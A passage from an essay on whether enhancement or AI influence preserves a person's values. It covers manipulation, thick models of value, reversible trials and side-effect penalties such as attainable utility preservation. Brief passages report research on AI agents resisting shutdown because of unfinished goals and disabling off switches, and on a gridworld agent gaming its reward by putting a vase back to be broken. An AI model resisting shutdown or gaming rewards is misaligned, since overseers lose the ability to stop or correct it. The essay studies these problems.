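This is more than 30 if the usual Bob's weight, *w*, is below 0.45, in which case the AI should convert Bob. But doubling all the usual Bob's ratings, which leaves his preferences the same, lowers the cut-off to about 0.27. Pettigrew's method therefore needs a common scale for different selves, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers dispute whether one exists. They add that each Bob would have a reason to exaggerate. If the usual Bob raised his objection to −1,000, the conspiracy theorist could reply with a larger number, and neither would have a reason to stop.

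Even with a common scale, the researcher could use the weighted average to decide whether to have the treatment, but not to judge whether it had preserved her values. A large enough benefit to her later self could outweigh the complete loss of what she cares about now.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people whose earlier and later selves are not opposed in this way. One example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate music that still bores her. She has some idea that the music is worth hearing, but knows that this idea is inadequate. If she learns to appreciate it, she will understand her original reason for taking the class better than she did when she acted on it. Her early approval is provisional, and she expects her later self to be the better judge.

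The doctors could look for this without a formal theory, by talking to the researcher's friends and looking at her bookshelves. If she had spent her evenings with mathematics textbooks before the treatment and felt that she was missing something, it is easier to see her new life as completing something she had started. This is harder if she had never thought about mathematics. However, Callard's student acquires her new value through her own work over months and can notice along the way if the music is not what she hoped, whereas a treatment might produce the love of mathematics in a week. People can also aspire to bad things. For example, a boy who admires a violent gang might practise being as hard as its members.

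### Manipulation and the way back

The student's teacher deliberately influences her values, and nobody objects. A salesman who exploits her loneliness also influences her deliberately, so a ban on manipulation has to distinguish him from the teacher. Dai argued that nobody knows how to define the difference.

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, asks which changes in values are legitimate. She treats human values as malleable, so the aim cannot be to prevent all change. Roughly, she judges a change by whether the person keeps the ability to examine and redirect it while it is happening. This test would separate Diana's case from Bob's, which the numbers could not do. After exercising, Diana can think about exercise at least as clearly as before. If believing the conspiracy theories leads Bob to distrust every source that might correct him, he has lost part of his ability to reconsider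 them. New parents may be too tired to reflect on what has happened to them, but they usually keep the ability to do so.

Doctors could test this without knowing the researcher's exact preference. They could ask her to make the best case against leaving medicine, and check whether she changes her mind when someone shows her an error and whether she still listens to friends who disagree with her. If she failed all these tests, she would have lost something important even if she was happy. Her values might still have changed if she passed, since a clever person can state an objection perfectly when it no longer moves her.

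*Freedom to return* is another safeguard. The doctors might promise to reverse the treatment after a year if the researcher asks. The promise protects someone who is unhappy with the result, but she is happy, so the doctors learn very little from her not asking. The parents in Paul's example cannot return at all, and hardly any would want to. The student in Callard's example can drop the class, and that option matters most early on, before the class has changed what she wants.

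A pause would be more informative than a standing offer. If the doctors could switch the treatment off for a month, as they could with the Dutch patient's stimulator, the woman who once wanted to cure the disease could look back on her year of mathematics. If she wanted to resume the treatment, it would have the approval of someone who had known both lives and was not then under its influence. This evidence would still be imperfect, because she might remember that the mathematics was wonderful without being able to follow it, and want it back for the same reason a former addict wants a drug. She and the doctors would need a way to tell whether her choice came from understanding or from craving.

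### Replacing preferences with something else

These standards still treat preference as what an intervention might damage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers should stop using preferences as their target altogether. They argue that a general-purpose assistant cannot simply match preferences, because preferences change and vary with context. It should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, as people expect of a good doctor or teacher, and everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards.

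This approach removes much of the need for a formal theory of the researcher's preferences when an AI runs her laboratory. The standards might require the AI to tell her about risks and forbid it from making her work more absorbing without her knowledge. Developers could write and check such rules without knowing how she ranks medicine and mathematics. They would still need some account of which agreements are fair and how the rules apply to unforeseen cases.

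But the proposal is about whether the AI has behaved properly, and an AI can behave properly while the researcher's values change. The proposal is less helpful for enhancement, because the treatment may change the people who make the agreement. If most of a society had the treatment and then relaxed the standards for giving it, their agreement would be genuine but would not show that the earlier society's values had survived.

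In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a list of preferences contains no reasons. Without reasons, a change of heart looks the same as an addiction, and the rejection of slavery looks like a shift in taste. Writing values down in plain words does not solve the problem. An AI instructed to "be helpful" may give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and the instruction alone is not enough to determine which response is right.

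They propose *thick models of value*, which represent what a value is about, what justifies it and how it relates to others. Under such a model, a new value could count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one, or if it explains when each of two old ones should give way. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect for the person she is talking to, and so learn when to be blunt.

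For the researcher, this would mean asking what reasons connect her old life to her new one. Perhaps she valued medicine partly because it helped her understand how living things work, and mathematics satisfies that wish more fully. But she would also need to explain what happened to her concern for sick children. If she says that mathematics will help more children in the long run, her doctors can check whether she acts as if she believes it. If she no longer mentions them, she has lost something she valued. These questions reveal more than asking whether she is satisfied. But the treatment has made her more intelligent, and an intelligent person can find a reason for nearly anything she has already come to want.

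Edelman and colleagues say that even choosing which questions to ask about someone's preferences requires a theory of value. They compare their approach to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without dictating what it says. Their theory can leave open which values a person should have, but it must define what counts as a value and as an improvement. A full version, precise enough for an AI to use, would be a formal theory of values rather than of preference.

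Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the concept of preference but describe preferences as layered and always under construction. A person has momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and more abstract values, and interacting with an AI can change all of these. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose five limits on how a system may change people. The system should not set the layers against one another, move people's preferences too far or too fast, or worsen the factual errors on which those preferences depend. People should endorse the result when they look back. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future.

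The limit on speed and distance shows how much theory these standards need. Let *θₜ* be the person's average preferences at time *t* with the system, and let *θₜ*⁰ be her average preferences under some baseline. The system must satisfy

*d*(*θ*₀, *θ*₀⁰) + *d*(*θ*₁, *θ*₁⁰) + … + *d*(*θ*_T, *θ*_T⁰) ≤ *B*,

where *B* is a fixed budget for influence, and no single distance may exceed a smaller limit. The distance *d* does the same job as the one in the doctor's test, and someone has to get *θ* from facts about the person, which was the job of *P*.

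Under the formula, any permanent change, even a welcome one, eventually exceeds a fixed budget. For example, a lasting shift of 0.1 uses 5 units of the budget in 50 steps and 50 units in 500. Because the formula compares averages, a system that was equally likely to turn a moderate voter into an extremist of the left or of the right might use none of the budget. Relying on the changed person's endorsement has the same weakness as the rule that let the AI convert Bob, although the other limits may prevent such a conversion.

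Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they have not decided on the baseline, the distances or the size of each limit. Each choice involves a moral commitment as well as a factual one. For example, a baseline of no intervention would be wrong for someone whose present preferences come from addiction. Their proposal replaces a theory of what people prefer with a theory of how their preferences may change, which might be easier to agree on but includes most of the theory it replaces.

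Smart and colleagues criticise the field without offering a formal replacement. They think it has borrowed its idea of value from economics, and they contrast this with *thick* descriptions in anthropology, which explain what an activity means to its participants. They also worry that developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge other models, which leaves people fewer chances to contest the values the models follow. They ask researchers to say what they mean by values, and an answer need not be mathematical. A good biographer could describe what medicine meant to the researcher in enough detail for her friends to recognise what had gone, but couldn't say how much of that meaning she could lose before her values had failed to survive.

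### A fair process and a bad result

Suppose the researcher has ten small treatments over ten years. Before each one, her doctors tell her everything they know and nobody pressures her. She can stop or go back at any time, and she approves of each step both before and after it. At the end, she no longer cares whether children suffer. Each treatment met every standard, but the result would have horrified her before the first one. Groups can lose things in the same way. Parents who speak a minority language may each decide, for good reasons, to raise their children in the majority one, and two generations later nobody can read the old poems or cares much about the loss.

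A defender of process standards can answer that if all ten steps were informed and free, the researcher learned something, and her earlier self's horror was a mistake. A distinction drawn by the philosopher John Rawls helps show where the two sides disagree. In a fair lottery, whoever wins is the right winner, because there is no other standard for who should win. A criminal trial does have another standard, whether the defendant committed the crime, so a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

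For someone who thinks people have no exact preference, a change of values may be more like the lottery, and a fair process may be all anyone could ask for. It is like the trial for someone who thinks they do, because the process is then only a way of finding or keeping the right answer, and people need evidence of how often it fails. DNA tests have given lawyers some of this evidence for trials. The tests showed that some convicted prisoners were innocent, so lawyers could go back to see which confessions and witnesses had misled the juries, but nobody has a comparable test for the researcher.

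## Keeping options open when values are uncertain

The medical researcher's doctors may never find out whether a treatment would preserve her values, but they still have to decide whether to give it. They can keep choices open until they know more by preferring a treatment they can undo, giving it in stages, and leaving the power to stop it with people who have not had it.

*Metis AI* (2026) summarises an argument from environmental economics for keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, staying able to act differently as information arrives has a positive "quasi-option value". A calculation that treats the decision as a one-time choice leaves this value out.

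### A trial that can be undone

The numbers in this example are an illustration and do not describe a real treatment. Suppose a treatment succeeds with probability 0.9 and the gain is then 1. Otherwise it ruins the researcher's values, a loss of 20. Giving it at once is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1,

so the doctors would do better to leave her alone, which is worth 0. Now suppose they can run a trial that costs 0.1 and then restore her completely if something has gone wrong. The trial reveals 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm. The doctors undo the failures they find, and only the remaining 2% of cases still lose 20. The plan is worth

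0.9 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The treatment is as dangerous as before, but the doctors can take back most of its failures.

The calculation has a hidden premise. To undo a failure, the doctors need some sign that appears when the treatment has damaged her values. If they detect a fraction *q* of failures, the plan is worth

0.9 − 2(1 − *q*) − 0.1 = 2*q* − 1.2,

which is zero when *q* is 60%. At 50% the plan loses 0.2, and the doctors should not start, even though they could reverse every step. The sign also has to track the damage. If an alarm went off at random in 80% of cases, they would complete the treatment in the other 20% and lose 0.32 on average.

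The researcher's friends could supply part of this sign, because they would notice gross loss. But if half of all failures were gross and the rest subtle, friends who noticed only the gross ones would catch just half of the failures, short of 60%. A second test would help only if it caught failures the first one missed. Repeating the test on everyone who passed would raise the plan's value to about 0.63 if the errors in the two rounds were independent, but would lower it to about 0.31 if the second round missed the same failures.

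If the treatment is reversible, doctors therefore need to know only that most failures would show, rather than that the treatment is safe. That claim is still about her values and still needs evidence. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that AI predictions can make radical uncertainty about a life-changing choice look like ordinary uncertainty. Doctors would make the same mistake if they wrote down 80% for a rate nobody had measured.

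The trial must also be reversible. Engineers can restore an emulation from a saved state, but a woman who stops taking a drug keeps her memories of the past year, and those memories may have changed her too.

### Stages and vetoes

Giving the treatment in stages limits the damage if harm grows with the dose. But the doctors should compare her with how she was at the start, not at the previous stage. Suppose each of ten stages removes 5% of her remaining concern for sick children, and the doctors accept any loss below 10%. If they compare each stage with the last, they will allow all ten, and she will lose 40% of her concern. If they compare each stage with the start, they will stop at the third. Stages offer less protection if the damage appears only above some threshold, because the early results will be reassuring even if the last one is very bad.

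People who have not had the treatment can make this comparison with unaltered judgement. This protects nothing unless they can stop further treatment as well as object to it. They may still judge poorly. If the researcher defends her new aims with an argument they cannot follow, they might block a good treatment or be persuaded to accept a bad one. In the example, a veto that stopped more than about 44% of successful treatments would eliminate the plan's entire value.

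A veto also gives the people it restrains a reason to remove it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an unfinished goal is enough to make an AI agent resist being stopped, even if it doesn't want power, because shutdown and redirection leave fewer goals within its reach. A researcher in the middle of a proof could resist for the same reason. The doctors could make stopping the default by choosing a drug that wears off unless they renew it. Forcing a reversal on her would be harder to justify, since by ordinary tests she is a competent patient refusing a medical procedure. The doctors could refuse to treat more people without raising that problem.

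People can keep a formal veto after they can no longer use it in practice. If a hospital came to depend on enhanced surgeons, its untreated managers could still forbid the treatment, but patients might die as a result. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes studying this problem in groups of AI agents. Researchers would sort cases of growth into those that remove one way for supervisors to intervene, those that remove all of them, and those where the evidence is inconclusive.

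### Penalties for closing off options

AI researchers have formalised the idea of keeping options open. Suppose a robot's designers reward it for crossing a room and forget to mention a vase in its path. They cannot list everything the robot should leave alone, but they can penalise it for making previously possible outcomes impossible.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world to another. The *reachability* of a state is, for example, 0.99ⁿ if the best route takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average, over all states *s*, of

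max(reachability of *s* after doing nothing − reachability of *s* now, 0).

Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more out of reach. An older method checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so it gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which can't be undone, so under the older method it would receive no extra penalty for then setting the kitchen on fire.

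Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of stand-in goals and penalises an action *a* by

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after taking action *a*. The agent maximises its task reward minus *λ* times this penalty, divided by the total it could achieve after doing nothing. A larger *λ* makes it more cautious.

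Suppose an AI running the researcher's laboratory could free a freezer by throwing out old tissue samples. If it does nothing, its ability to achieve three stand-in goals is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If it throws out the samples, these scores become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is the sum of the changes, 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.7, which the AI divides by 1.9, the total of the scores if it does nothing. With the penalty's weight, *λ*, at the paper's default of 0.67, the AI should keep the samples unless the freezer is worth more than about 0.25. None of the three goals has to be the researcher's own. The method relies on the fact that actions that damage many goals usually damage the right one too.

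The behaviour of an agent penalised for changing its surroundings depends on the baseline used to measure the change. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. In another test, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When it was penalised for departures from a world in which it had never acted, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removed both faults.

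Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gains as well as losses in its ability to achieve goals. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve almost any goal better than one that has been switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

### What the experiments found

These early tests used gridworlds, small maps of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the 2019 experiments, attainable utility preservation gave the best result in all five worlds, a version of relative reachability did so in three, and an ordinary learning agent in two. Attainable utility preservation worked with as few as five randomly chosen stand-in goals. However, the agent that succeeded in all five worlds had a perfect model of its world, and a version that learned without one did not leave the off switch alone.

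In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. They tested this in a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, where collecting a coin is irreversible. An agent rewarded for reversibility jammed both boxes against walls, as did an agent with no such reward. An agent with the exact future-task reward jammed neither, and one with a learned approximation of that reward averaged 0.53 side effects per round.

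In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, using a single stand-in goal. In the best of four tasks, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In another, it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and in a third it earned less than the ordinary agent. The agent did worse with larger sets of stand-in goals, and it stopped moving when the penalty was high enough. Turner and his colleagues advise developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

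Progress towards realistic settings has been slow. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that important problems remained. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still describes such measures as usable only in fairly simple worlds, partly because the agent must observe the whole state. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to language-model agents by making the agents more cautious after each observed loss and less cautious after safe actions. This again requires someone to recognise a loss.

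A theorem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) shows when keeping options open is the right policy. It concerns an assistant that does not know its user's goal but will learn it later. Until then, the assistant should balance the reward it expects now against its ability to achieve whatever goal the user names. If the user will never name a goal, keeping options open has no value and the assistant should follow its best guess. The theorem assumes that the user knows her goal and states it completely. The researcher may be unable to do that, and a treatment might alter the goal before she states it.

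### Applying the idea to people

The experiments did not test using these penalties to judge changes in people. The doctors would need to protect the researcher's options, but, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.

Some researchers have proposed AI that does this. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had an assistant increase a person's control over her surroundings instead of guessing her goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a person's influence over the future gives a lower bound on how well she can expect to do. One condition is that her possible goals are spread evenly over outcomes, which leaves out what her friends know about the goals she is likely to have.

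*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by how many possible goals she could attain and how reliably. If she can choose among *k* goals and be sure of attaining any one, her power is log₂ *k*, so eight such goals give 3. The AI does not need to know which goal she wants, but it needs a model of how she would act if she had each one. The measure ignores which goals she can attain. If those eight goals were careers, and a treatment closed them off and opened eight others, her power would still be 3, whereas relative reachability would count the eight losses. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to a companion paper.

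None of these measures would detect the change that worries the doctors. Suppose the treatment raises the researcher's chance of finding the cure, if she tried, from 20% to 50%, but also removes her wish to try. A penalty for lost options would be zero. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the treatment, but only because it made her more capable, and the penalty would be the same if she still wanted the cure. Each measure is based on how well someone could pursue a goal if she had it, so it protects the ability to pursue old values but not the wish to. That ability is still worth protecting if some untreated people still have the wish, or if the doctors can restore hers.

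### The cost of waiting

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for comparison when it is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty when the outcome is compared with that crash. Delay can also permanently close options. If the treatment would have helped the researcher find the cure, some children will die while the doctors run their trial. *From Emergence to Reversibility* similarly notes that shutting a system down completely satisfies any limit on risk but provides no service.

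Suppose, in the earlier example, that leaving the researcher alone is worth −2 because of some outside danger that her work might avert. Giving the treatment at once, at −1.1, is now better than refusing it, although it is no safer. If undoing a failure returns everyone to −2, the plan with a trial is worth

0.9 − 0.02 × 20 − 0.08 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.24.

The doctors should therefore still run the trial unless the loss from delay exceeds 1.34. A much weaker sign would also be enough. If the delay causes no loss, the trial is better than immediate treatment as long as it reveals about 6% of failures.

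People can also agree on a ranking while disagreeing about the risks. In the original example, where doing nothing is worth 0, a trial that reveals 80% of failures is better than immediate treatment whenever the chance of failure is above about 0.6%. If one doctor put that chance at 2% and another at 30%, they would agree that a trial is better than immediate treatment. They would disagree about whether to treat her at all, because the plan with a trial is better than doing nothing only if the chance of failure is below 18%.

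Rough experience can help rank options whose dangers nobody can list. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes an argument by Grant and Quiggin for preferring the better-understood of two options. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar one. This favours a mild enhancement over a radical one, provided that surprises in this field are mostly bad and the mild one is enough to deal with the danger it is meant to address.

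People can still reach opposite rankings. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve the chance of developing AI safely. The online essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that emulations would probably be worth the risk, given the danger from AI. But it opposes the research because scientists would have to understand parts of the brain first, and AI companies would probably use those discoveries before anyone had built an emulation. A theory of preference would not settle this disagreement, which is mainly about who would use the discoveries and how soon.
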